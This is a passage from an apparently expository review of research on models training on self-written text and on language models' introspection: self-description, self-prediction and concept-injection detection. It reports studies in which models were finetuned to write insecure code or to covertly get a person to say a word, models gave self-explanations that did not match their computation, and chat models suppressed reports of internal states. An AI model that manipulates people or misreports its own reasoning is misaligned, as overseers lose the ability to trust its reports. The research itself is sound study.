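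The highest score in the table came from simply asking the model to rewrite the passage in a few different ways, before any reward training. Reward training then made the rewrites shorter and the results worse. Cheong and colleagues suspect that the model learned to prefer short, safe rewrites, which contain fewer errors but also fewer facts. They left the original passage out of the training text and used a different model with settings tuned for SEAL's, so their result does not refute SEAL. It does suggest that the benefit of reward training depends heavily on the set-up.

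Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, question whether reward training is worthwhile. They repeatedly ran seven fixed prompts based on research into how people learn, asking for key concepts, a mind map, a case study, a discussion between two readers and so on. When every method had the same large amount of training text, this matched or beat SEAL, Active Reading and several other complicated methods. Tang and colleagues found that text from reward-trained models becomes repetitive as its quantity grows. They also report that accuracy rose with more text, from 58.2% with five rewrites per passage (the number SEAL used) to 70.7% with 27. Zweiger and colleagues report only 43.8% with five rewrites, so scores from the two papers are not directly comparable.

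A model can also change its weights without writing any training text. In *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026), a model with 27 billion weights compares its activations on mathematics problems it solved with those on problems it failed, then writes a program that alters some of its weights. Results on a separate set of 500 problems determine which of eight proposed edits to keep. After five rounds, accuracy on another 500 problems rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, a gain of 29 correct answers out of 2,000. This is closer to reorganising existing knowledge than SEAL is, but the gain is small. The model also received new problems in every round and was told which of its answers were right.

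### How much can training extract from the same text?

Rewriting would matter less if ordinary training already extracted everything useful from a text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with as much computation as the models could use. They measured the models' loss, or average error in predicting each token, on new web text.

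With standard settings, more passes over the text helped at first, but then the models overfitted and the loss rose. Larger models eventually did worse too. The best result was a loss of 3.75. Much stronger regularisation removed this limit. The best weight decay for the largest models was about 30 times the usual value, and with tuned settings the loss fell steadily as models grew:

loss = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43,

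where N is the number of weights in billions. For a model with 0.3 billion weights, the formula gives about 3.6. Even an infinitely large model would not get below 3.43.

*Ensembles* did better. Kim and colleagues trained several models on the same text, with different starting weights and document orders, and averaged their logits. For models with 0.3 billion weights, the estimated limit was 3.34, or 3.27 when each member overfitted slightly more than is best for a single model. With ever larger members as well, it was 3.17. They cite Allen-Zhu and Li's theoretical explanation that a single model tends to learn only one of several features that would each give the right answer. Different members learn different features, so together they use more of what the text contains.

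They estimate that standard training would need 5.17 times as much text to match this last limit, which assumes infinitely many infinitely large models. The best ensemble they trained, five models with 1.4 billion weights each, was equivalent to standard training on 3.75 times as much text. It also beat the best standard model by about 9 percentage points on average across three question-answering tests that they had not looked at while choosing their methods.

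Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, so the researchers compressed one of eight models into a student the size of a single member. They used *distillation*, which trains a student model on a teacher's output. The ensemble generated text without any prompt, and the student learned from a mixture of this and the original text. The student's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model trained in the ordinary way, so it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over that model.

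The most surprising result came from a teacher and student of the same size, each with 0.3 billion weights. The student started from random weights and learned from the original text mixed with text generated by its teacher. It ended up much better than the teacher, with a loss about the same as the limit for infinitely large single models. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality because the teacher had left much of the information in the original text unused.

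Allen-Zhu and Li's theory treats this as a hidden ensemble, since the new student learns some features from the teacher and others by itself. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) later reported a result that fits this explanation in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*. When they combined these methods with ensembles, rewritten documents gave a further benefit, but text from a same-size teacher did not.

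Of these experiments, this one tests recoding most cleanly, because no text, questions or knowledge came from outside. The student used far more computation than an ordinary model, but that can't fully explain its advantage, since more passes over the data had stopped helping the ordinary model. The advantage appears mainly in better predictions of similar text, which is a weaker kind of transfer than reversing a fact or combining two facts.

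### Is self-written text new data?

Suppose a document records that a woman was born in Lyon in 1950. A model rewriting it could add that she turned 20 in 1970, which follows from the document, or that she was born in France, which requires knowing where Lyon is. If the model that will be trained on the text wrote both sentences, they add no information beyond what the model and the document already contained together. If a stronger model wrote them, the location of Lyon may be new information to the model being trained.

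So self-written text is new data for the training algorithm, which receives new sentences, but not for the system as a whole. "Reprocessing" and "new data" can both be accurate descriptions, as long as the same model writes the text and learns from it, and no information comes from elsewhere. The methods above meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Method | Writer | Other outside help |
|---|---|---|
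| Active Reading, general | A model of the learner's size | General study instructions |
| SEAL | The learner | Rewards based on questions and answers |
| Seven fixed prompts, on Wikipedia passages | The same model as the learner | Prompts based on research into learning |
| Distillation between equal-sized models | A model trained on the same text | None |
| Rewritten web documents (Kim and colleagues, 2026) | A model about 27 times larger, trained on other text | Instructions for rewriting |

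In the last method, Kim and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rewrite each of 164,000 web documents 32 times in the style of Wikipedia, then trained a model with 300 million weights on the original and rewritten text. This was equivalent to training on 1.48 times as much original text. Joining all the versions of a document into one long text raised the figure to 1.64, and inserting explanations of how each part of a document leads to the next raised it to 1.80. Llama had learned from far more than 200 million tokens, so some of the gain could come from knowledge it passed on. They expect the gains to remain when the rewriting model is trained only on the same text, but such a model would need much more text and computation than they had.

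Other results suggest that the writer's extra knowledge is often not the main cause of the benefit. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found that, for most ways of rephrasing web text, writers with more than a billion weights were barely better than smaller ones. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) describes earlier work in which a learner with 3 billion weights benefited even though the writer was trained on the same pretraining text as the learner.

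Lin and colleagues tested directly whether it matters which model writes the text. Their 8-billion-weight model scored 66.3% after training on text written by a model of its own size and 62.3% after training on text by a 70-billion-weight model. A 70-billion-weight learner also did better with text from a model of its own size, scoring 77.1%, compared with 71.5% for text from the smaller one. They suggest that a model learns best from text close to what it already understands. The larger learner's scores call for caution, though, because the paper also reports that it scored 75.8% before any of this training. That is hard to believe when a much larger model from the same family scored 17.1% on the broader test.

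A stronger writer sometimes helps, depending on the task. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) replaced GPT-4.1 with a weaker writer when teaching models new facts. Accuracy stayed high on questions about causes, but depended more on the writer for direct recall and for questions that combine several facts.

The term "fixed data" can be misleading even when the learner writes its own text, because the learner also draws on its pretraining. The Llama model in the Active Reading experiments had almost certainly seen the Wikipedia articles several times during pretraining, so rewriting them may have worked partly by making weakly stored facts easier to recall, as well as by teaching new ones. The model had also learned from pretraining what a good explanation or quiz question looks like. A network that knew only the documents could not have studied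 them in this way.

Few of these studies match computation completely. Lin and colleagues gave each rewriting method about the same number of words, and Tang and colleagues matched the amount of training text. These controls work well for comparing one way of rewriting with another, but less well for comparing rewriting with repetition, because training repeatedly on the original documents uses no computation for writing. SEAL's training loop also uses extra computation, which the same model without rewards could have used to write more text. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that more text would have helped a lot.

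Rewriting can also drop details or introduce errors, and a model that trains only on its own rewrites has no way to correct them. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* concludes that models still need the original web text for common sense and varied language. The same-size student that beat its teacher also needed the original text in its training mixture.

*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a method whose timing is closer to Karmiloff-Smith's theory. The method trains a model on a fixed dataset until the model stops improving, then adjusts the writer to produce text that is more informative for that model, and repeats. The rewriting therefore responds to what the model has already learned. But a model that has stopped improving may still make many mistakes, so this is not redescription after mastery.

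The best challenge to the idea that models need varied wordings is *KItCAT* (2026), which corrupts part of the input during training, for instance by masking words, and has the model predict the original text. On questions about a set of company documents, a model trained this way on the original text alone scored 26.84, while a model given ordinary training on nine times as much text, including paraphrases, scored 22.35. With ordinary training on the original text, the model began to overfit within seven passes. Corruption prevents the model from relying on the exact words before a fact, and varied wordings may do the same. Corruption adds no facts or sentences and needs no second model, so in this case the way the model processed the text mattered more than the number of versions it saw. Combining corruption with paraphrases improved the results further, so corruption does not fully replace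 paraphrasing.

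## Can language models describe accurately what they have learned?

A language model that rewrites a document can state things the document only implies, but it may not be able to describe its own behaviour accurately, even on tasks it does well. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the sum while another works out that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens, which is the method taught in schools. It had presumably learned this explanation from people who do add that way.

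Models can also fail to report the influence of something written in their prompt. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". They worded the hint so that it changed the model's answer about half the time. But when they asked whether the hint made a difference, the model predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases.

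### Three routes to a correct self-description

Suppose a model finetuned to prefer risky bets correctly describes itself as a risk-taker. It could have arrived at this description in at least three ways.

- **Shared cause.** One learned change drives both the behaviour and the description. If finetuning strengthens the idea of risk inside the model, this could push it towards the riskier bet and also towards the word "risk" when someone asks what it prefers.
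- **Inference.** The model works out the answer from evidence that anyone could use, such as its earlier choices in the same conversation or general knowledge about language models.
- **Internal reading.** Some process takes the state behind the choice as its input and puts it into words.

The causal condition for self-knowledge is that the state being described must help produce the description. Internal reading meets this condition, but inference from general knowledge doesn't. Shared cause is harder to classify because the learned change produces both the risky choices and the description, but the description doesn't depend on what the model actually does. If later training blocked the risky choices and left the original change in place, the model might still call itself a risk-taker.

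### Naming a habit after seeing only examples of it

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues finetuned models on examples of a behaviour without describing it. Some models learned to choose risky lotteries, and some to avoid them. Others learned to write code with security flaws, or to play Make Me Say, a game in which the model tries to get a person to use a certain word without using it first. The models could then report the new tendency, with no hints in the prompt and no record of their earlier choices to infer it from. General knowledge about language models doesn't explain the result either, since a model relying on it would give the same answer whether it had been trained to seek risk or to avoid it.

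That leaves shared cause and internal reading. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, studied how little a model has to change before it gives such descriptions. They finetuned open models with *low-rank adapters*, which leave the original weights W frozen and train a small addition to them. In the smallest version, called rank 1, the addition consists of a row of numbers A and a column of numbers B. For an input x, the layer then computes

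h = Wx + α(Ax)B,

where α is a fixed scale. Ax is a single number, so the adapter can only add more or less of one fixed direction, B. In a layer with 4,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, W has 4 million weights and the adapter has 5,000.

Bozoukov and colleagues also tried adding a constant vector to the activations of a model they had not finetuned. They obtained one vector by comparing activations with and without the adapter and taking the main direction of the difference. They found another by searching directly for a vector that made the answers in the finetuning data more likely. The table shows how often the model's answers to questions about itself counted as self-aware. In Make Me Say, the target word was "ring" or "spring".

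| What changed in the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger adapters in every layer | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Rank-1 adapter in one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| Vector taken from the adapter | 100% | 76% | 64% | 53% |
| Vector found by direct search | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

The last row is good evidence that the model's behaviour and its description of that behaviour share a cause. The search was for a vector that would make the model behave as the training examples did, and the same vector made it describe that behaviour. The rank-1 scores may be slightly too high, since they come from whichever layer worked best.

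The vectors for different behaviours pointed in largely unrelated directions. Bozoukov and colleagues trained one copy of a model on risky choices and another on insecure code, then compared their vectors. The cosine similarities ranged from −0.27 to 0.19, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Vectors for risk produced self-aware answers about code at most 22% of the time, and vectors for code produced self-aware answers about risk even less often. They conclude that the models may be adopting separate "self-aware personas" and lack a unified self-awareness.

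This goes a little further than the evidence. The vectors set the state that a model would have to report, and that state should differ between behaviours. The original model could still have a general process for reading those states, which comparing the vectors would not reveal. Asking the altered models about other people would help. A model should also describe strangers as risk-takers if the vector only makes risk more prominent, but not if the model is reading its own preferences.

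### Reporting how much each consideration counts

A model can answer "risk or safety?" correctly half the time by guessing. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) uses a harder task, in which a model has to report how much weight it gives each of several considerations.

They finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth chose between condos, for instance, and Thor between refrigerators. The options always differed in the same five attributes, and each character had a random weight between −100 and +100 for every attribute. The character chose the option with the higher total

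Σ wᵢoᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight and oᵢ is how much of attribute i the option has. To take a case with only two attributes, suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of −40 and quiet a weight of 70. A condo that scores 0.9 for height and 0.2 for quiet gets −36 + 14 = −22. One that scores 0.3 and 0.6 gets −12 + 42 = 30, so Macbeth takes the second condo.

The models saw 50 choices by each character but never the weights. Plunkett and colleagues then had the models make new choices and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind them. The estimates correlated closely with the intended weights (r = 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini), so the models had learned most of the preferences. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The table shows how well the answers correlated with the weights the models actually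 used.

| Reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, before learning the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After also practising reports on other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences nobody had trained, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Preferences nobody had trained, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Common sense alone cannot explain the models' reports, because the correlations in the first row are near zero. Most people like high ceilings, but the weights were random, so Macbeth was just as likely to dislike them. The models also could not have inferred the weights from their own choices, because they never made choices and reported weights in the same conversation.

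Plunkett and colleagues gave the models the correct weights for half the characters as practice and tested them on the other half. A correlation of 0.54 between reported and actual weights means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the actual weights, and a correlation of 0.74 means they account for about 55%. The highest correlation anyone has observed in people is about 0.80.

The last two rows cover 100 new characters, for whom the models had to rely on their own idea of each character's preferences, such as what Jean Valjean would want in a cereal. Practice helped here too, so it did more than improve recall of the trained weights. But these preferences came from common sense, so common sense is also a good guide to them. The models might have learned to turn common sense into more accurate numbers, and another model with the same practice might have done as well. Plunkett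 and colleagues did not test this.

How the models produce their reports remains open. Finetuning may have trained them to report the weights accurately without inspecting their internal processes. They may also have learned about the characters whose choices they were trained on. A model that reads fifty of Macbeth's choices could learn that he dislikes high ceilings, just as it might learn this about a person in a novel, and then use this belief both to choose for him and to describe him. The description would be correct, but it would show the model's knowledge of Macbeth as much as its knowledge of itself.

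### Does a model predict itself better than another model can?

Introspection, as philosophers describe it, gives a person access to thoughts that other people cannot observe. Similarly, a language model has *privileged access* if it can report facts about itself more accurately than an outside observer could infer them from the same behavioural evidence. One way to test for this is to give two models the same evidence about one of them and compare how well each predicts that model's behaviour.

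In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about the answers they would give to hypothetical prompts, such as what the second letter of the answer would be or whether it would be an even number. The models had to reply immediately, without writing out the answer first. Before any training, they did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common reply.

Binder and colleagues then finetuned Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 questions of this kind about its own behaviour, and finetuned GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. On types of prompt that neither model had been trained on, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o. When they reversed the roles, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama. GPT-4o was the more capable model, so general ability can't explain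 why it predicted Llama's behaviour less accurately than Llama did. More training examples probably wouldn't have helped GPT-4o, because its accuracy in predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000.

The models trained on themselves could also predict, to some extent, the probabilities of their less likely answers. Suppose a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second letter is then "a" 70% of the time, and a well-calibrated model would predict "a" with 70% probability. The training data included only the most likely answer for each prompt, not these percentages. In one test of this kind, training Llama on its own behaviour still cut the average error in its predicted probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points. Training a different model on Llama's behaviour reduced the error only to 21.3 points.

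In a further experiment, Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o that had already learned to predict its own behaviour and changed that behaviour by finetuning it on 1,000 answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new training data contained no questions about hypothetical behaviour. On prompts where the model's answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The predictions evidently depend on whatever produces the behaviour, since a stored list of facts about the old model would not have changed when the behaviour did.

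Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself. Given the phrase "Near the summits of Mount", it might compute the continuation it would give, such as "Fuji", and then extract the second letter, "u". This resembles answering a two-hop question without writing down the intermediate answer. Self-simulation would also explain why the models failed to predict features of long answers, such as the main character in a story they would write, since a model can't compute a whole story before producing its first word.

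Simulation is at most a limited form of internal reading, because it gives the model access to the answer it is about to produce but not to why it would produce it. Models often abandon a correct answer when someone asks "Are you sure?", so it would be useful if they could predict when they will. Llama had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting its own behavior here. It was 74.5% accurate, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior with 76.5% accuracy. Training on self-prediction also brought no consistent improvement on broader tests of self-knowledge.

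### Explaining one's own activations

Li and colleagues looked for privileged access to a model's internal workings. They started from *features*, which are directions in a model's activations that other researchers had found and labelled automatically. For example, a direction active for "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might be labelled "city names". They inserted such a direction into an explainer model's input in place of a word, and trained the explainer to produce the label. They then tested the explainer on new features and on complete activation patterns.

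The target model was always Llama 3.1 8B. For new features, another language model judged how closely each description matched the existing label. For complete patterns, the score was 100 times the correlation between the actual activity and the activity predicted from the description.

| Explainer | New features | Complete patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
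| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after aligning its activations with the target's | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without training, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The smaller Llama model explained its own features better than Qwen or the much larger Llama model did. It also needed less training. With 0.8% of the examples, it reached 71–89% of its final scores, depending on the measure, while Qwen reached 24–66% of its final scores, which were lower.

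But Llama 3 8B, an earlier model, explained the target about as well as the target explained itself. This result counts against privileged access if that means no other model can explain the target as well. Li and colleagues found that explainers did better the more their activations resembled the target's, and their conclusion that models explain themselves best also covers close relatives of the target.

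Their other two tasks were about cause and effect. In one, they took an activation from the target model as it processed a sentence about Rome and inserted it as the model processed a sentence about Paris. The explainer had to predict whether the target's answer would change from France, and to what. The other task used the multiple-choice hints that the untrained Qwen had failed to report. After training, Qwen predicted the full outcome correctly for 64.0% of the changes to its activations and 83.4% of the hints. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same facts about Qwen, was correct for 54.1% and 58.1%. Without training, Qwen was correct for 5.0% and 8.9%.

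### When is better access also self-knowledge?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model's advantage in explaining its own activations comes from its architecture. The model already processes activations in that format, whereas another model must first learn to translate them. On this view, Llama's success in explaining its own features does not involve introspection.

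The table above supports this argument. Aligning the activations of the 70-billion-weight Llama with those of the target more than doubled its score on complete patterns, and the earlier Llama needed no alignment. Li and colleagues interpret their results in much the same way, so they and Singh and colleagues disagree mainly about whether such an advantage should be called privileged access.

A shared format explains less of the result with the hints, because both explainers received only text in that case. Qwen's large advantage there resembles what Binder and colleagues found. Qwen might compute its answer with and without the hint and compare the two, but nobody has shown that it does.

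Singh and colleagues hold that privileged access is not enough for introspection in a strong sense. They also require *second-order computation*, in which the model represents something about its own representations, for example that it produced an answer by guessing. Reading hidden states is not sufficient, because every layer of a transformer does that. A model uses its hidden states to judge whether a review is positive, for instance, but nobody would call this introspection. Self-simulation fails the requirement because it extracts a property of the answer without representing how the model arrived at it.

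This is a higher standard than the causal condition for self-knowledge. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that some philosophers think people know their own minds less directly, for example by inferring their own mental states the way they infer other people's. Binder and colleagues defined introspection by what a model can report and deliberately left the mechanism open. Singh and colleagues accept that researchers who use such functional definitions are not claiming that models have the stronger ability.

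Siyuan Song and colleagues propose a different standard, which, according to Singh and colleagues, requires a model's self-report to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same or less computation. The self-prediction results do badly by this standard. Anyone can run Llama on the prompt and read the second letter of its answer, which takes about as much computation as asking Llama to predict the letter and is far more accurate. Binder and colleagues concede that, for this reason, their tasks have no practical use.

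Song and colleagues also reported negative results in 2025. In one study, they compared models' stated judgements of whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities the models gave the same sentences. A model's judgements predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model. In another study, they asked models about their sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. The models could appear to report the setting, but they did not meet the stricter standard. Song and colleagues did not finetune the models for these tasks, and Binder and colleagues also found almost no ability to predict behaviour before finetuning. The results are therefore compatible, and they suggest that ordinary training produces little of this ability.

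Finetuning may install a mechanism for one task, so a finetuned model's success may reveal nothing about a general ability. Singh and colleagues therefore concentrate on models without such training. Their experiments show that a task can easily seem to require access to internal states when it does not. In a 2025 study by Li Ji-An and colleagues, a model saw sentences with labels that the researchers had computed from its own activations. It then labelled new sentences fairly well, which the researchers took as evidence that it could monitor its activations. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier did equally well using the words' initial representations, before any layer had processed them. The model may have relied on a pattern in the sentences, such as whether each described something unethical.

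In another study, Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models false statements, such as "the capital of France is Rome", that conflicted with stored facts. The models learned from examples in the prompt to predict labels for how strong each belief was inside them. Llama 3 70B predicted the label for its stored belief correctly 46% of the time. A linear classifier that used only the initial representations of two words, such as "France" and "Rome", was correct 50% of the time, although it had no information about the conflict. Singh and colleagues suspect that the labels partly reflect how common the words are.

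These controls show that the tasks don't require privileged access, but not that the models lack it. In a further control, Singh and colleagues computed the labels from an arbitrary direction in the activations, and Llama's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the more common label. Llama may have been unable to read that direction, or the prompt may have contained too few examples to show which direction to read. Concept injection avoids the problem of clues in the input. Researchers add the pattern for a concept to a model's activations and ask whether the model detects it.

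### Does better description follow re-representation?

In Karmiloff-Smith's theory, a learner can describe a skill only after recoding it. None of these studies tests whether language models must also recode what they have learned before they can describe it accurately. Bozoukov and colleagues examined models after finetuning but not during it, so they can't tell whether a model can name a new habit as soon as it acquires it or only later, as the theory predicts.

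Their results suggest that some habits need no recoding. A language model learns about risk from its pretraining text in a form it can already put into words. Finetuning may only have to strengthen this representation, which then affects both the model's choices and its descriptions of them. The French children, by contrast, could not state the rule for choosing articles when they learned to follow it.

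The choice weights come closer to a new description of what a model has learned. A model probably had no ready-made representation of how much Macbeth cares about ceilings, and it was finetuned only on choices, yet it could state approximate numbers afterwards. Similarly, the network that Wang and colleagues trained on comparisons between entities learned attribute values that it had never had to produce. But Plunkett and colleagues measured only outputs, so the numbers could come from a recoding of the learned preferences or from a description that formed alongside them. The improvement with practice isn't evidence of recoding either, because the models received new examples of correct reports, so the training data was not held fixed.

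There is better evidence that a change of format can help a model describe activations. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* describes a model that explained its own activation patterns unreliably, sometimes giving plausible explanations that were entirely made up. The paper reports that an adapter with only a few thousand parameters fixed this by changing how the patterns entered the model. The adapter was trained on patterns paired with known descriptions, so it also received new information about what the patterns meant.

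Li and colleagues' alignment for the 70-billion-weight Llama separates the two effects better. They trained it to match the two models' activations on ordinary web text, without using any descriptions. When the larger model was then trained on descriptions, it did much better with the alignment than without it. Putting the activations into a more suitable format therefore made the descriptions more accurate, but the researchers supplied the recoding, and the activations came from another model.

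## Which kinds of training produce reports about internal states?

In most tests of self-description, researchers don't know exactly which internal state a model ought to report. With concept injection they do, because they add the pattern to the model's activations themselves. They can therefore compare models at different stages of training to see which ones report it.

### How concept injection works

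Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, introduced the method using Anthropic's Claude models. To get a pattern for "bread", he recorded a model's activations at one layer just after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. In a new conversation, he told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On injection trials, he replaced the activations h at that layer with

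h + αv,

where v is the pattern and α sets the strength. On control trials he added nothing.

A model's claim to notice an injection is a *detection* if there was one, and a *false positive* if the trial was a control. *Identification* means naming the right concept. It is less impressive than detection because adding the pattern for bread makes any model more likely to mention bread. A trial counted as a success only if the model claimed an injection before it named the concept.

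Lindsey requires an introspective report to be accurate and to depend causally on the state it describes (grounding). That influence must stay inside the network and not pass through text the model has already written (internality). The model must also represent something about the state, for instance that a thought is out of place, and not just put the state into words. He calls this metacognitive representation, and his evidence for it is only indirect.

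Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. None of the production models gave a false positive in 100 control trials. Weak injections often went unnoticed, and very strong ones made the answers incoherent. Sometimes the model denied an injection but still mentioned the concept. In one case, it said it detected nothing, then added that the ocean remained calm.

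An injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey tested this by injecting concepts while Opus 4.1 answered unrelated questions whose usual answer was no, and found no increase in affirmative answers. Smaller models can fail this control. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, found that injections made Llama 3.1 8B more likely to say it had detected a thought, but also increased its tendency to say that humans can breathe underwater by the same amount. The two effects correlated at 0.999 across 40 combinations of injection layer and strength.

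Lindsey also tested whether models use earlier internal states without being asked to introspect. He put an unrelated word into a model's previous answer and asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident, but did so less often if he had injected the matching concept before the word appeared. Injecting it afterwards had no such effect. Injection worked best at an earlier layer in this experiment than in the detection test, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

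### Which stage of training matters

The base models that Lindsey tested, which had only been through pretraining, did no better than chance. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found the same in Gemma3-27B. The base model claimed an injection on 42.3% of control trials and about 40% of injection trials. The finished chat model had no false positives and detected 38% of injections on average across 500 concepts, though its detection rate varied from almost always for garlic to never for mirrors.

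To find out when the ability appears, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have released a checkpoint from each stage of training. After pretraining, and again after supervised finetuning on example answers, the model made many false claims. It first told injection trials from control trials after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. The loss for each pair is

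−log σ(β[(log p(better) − log p₀(better)) − (log p(worse) − log p₀(worse))]).

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, p₀ is that probability before this stage, β is a constant and σ is the logistic function. If training raises both answers' log probabilities by 2, the loss doesn't change. It falls only when the better answer becomes more probable relative to the worse one.

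Macar and colleagues then trained the supervised checkpoint in several ways on the same 5,000 pairs. The first column of results is the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, in percentage points. The second is the share of injections that the model both detected and named.

| Further training | Detection minus false positives | Detected and named |
|---|---|---|
| None | −11.5 | 1.7% |
| DPO | +14.4 | 7.0% |
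| DPO without p₀ | +12.8 | 5.8% |
| A different loss that compares the two answers | +14.3 | 6.8% |
| DPO with "better" and "worse" assigned at random | +0.6 | 3.6% |
| DPO with "better" and "worse" reversed | −21.8 | 1.0% |
| Supervised finetuning on the better answers | −13.5 | 4.6% |
| Supervised finetuning on the worse answers | −16.2 | 4.6% |

Training on good example answers was evidently not enough. Training on pairs of answers helped, but only when the labels consistently marked the better one. The subject of the pairs mattered much less. Training on a single subject, such as mathematics, code or multilingual text, gave differences between +3.8 and +14.9, and no subject was necessary. One possible explanation is that two answers to the same prompt share most of their content, so comparing them isolates what makes an answer good, such as not making unsupported claims. Macar and colleagues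 did not identify the cause.

This is close to a fixed-data comparison, but supervised finetuning on the better answers never showed the model the worse ones. A fairer control would finetune on both answers, each labelled as better or worse. The judge also counted incoherent responses as failures to detect, which might be why some differences are negative. The advantage disappeared when β was 0.5 instead of 0.1. When Macar and colleagues applied DPO to the Gemma base model, the best difference was +4.6, compared with +38.2 for the finished chat model, so other parts of Gemma's training must matter too.

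The content of the training pairs did matter when finished chat models received further preference training. Pairs that favoured affirming internal states over denying them improved detection in most of the five models, with few false positives. Pairs that favoured emotional language mostly produced false claims.

### Is the model unable to detect injections or reluctant to report them?

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests, and often to deny having thoughts. Macar and colleagues computed a *refusal direction* from the difference between Gemma's activations on harmful and harmless instructions, then removed that direction from the model's activations. At a low injection strength, detection of injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%.

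The model's threshold for reporting an injection may simply have fallen. Suppose, as in signal detection theory, that the model's internal evidence for an injection follows a bell curve of the same width on trials with and without one, and that the model reports an injection whenever the evidence passes the threshold. A detection rate of 63.8% and a false-positive rate of 7.3% then put the two curves about 1.8 standard deviations apart. If the curves stay where they are and the threshold rises until detection falls to 10.8%, the false-positive rate falls to about 0.1%, which a test could easily record as zero. A change in threshold could therefore explain the whole effect.

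In another experiment, Macar and colleagues trained a single vector to improve Gemma's reports and added it to the activations on every trial. On 100 concepts not used to train it, detection rose by 75 percentage points without any false positives. The vector was the same with and without an injection, so it couldn't have supplied the information that distinguished the two kinds of trial, which must already have been in the network.

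*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports similar signs of suppression in two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. On trials where the models denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in their middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than on control trials. Later layers then lowered this ratio.

### Evidence carriers and gates

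Macar and colleagues looked for the circuit Gemma uses to detect injections. They used *transcoders*, separately trained approximations of parts of the model that are easier to interpret than the parts themselves. In the layers just after the injection, they found hundreds of thousands of *evidence carriers*, features that become more active as the activations move further in a particular direction. Some are tied to specific concepts, such as geological terms for granite. In later layers they found *gates*, features that promote the answer "no" and are most active when there is no injection. Evidence carriers suppress the gates, and when the gates' activity is low enough, the model can answer "yes".

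A simplified gate shows why this takes two steps. Let x be how far an injection moves the activations along one axis, and let

gate = max(0, 3 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x)).

The two inner terms are evidence carriers, one for each direction. The gate is 3 when x is 0, and drops to 1 when x is 2 or −2. A single linear unit can't do this, because if a shift in one direction lowers its output, the opposite shift raises it. Consistent with this, experiments found that for 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, Gemma detected both the difference between their patterns and its exact opposite.

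Interventions show that the gates affect the model's answer. When Macar and colleagues reset 200 gates to their activity on control trials, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' activity from injection trials into control trials made the model claim an injection up to 25.1% of the time. The role of the evidence carriers is less certain. Removing them roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate, but removing the top-ranked ones reduced detection only modestly.

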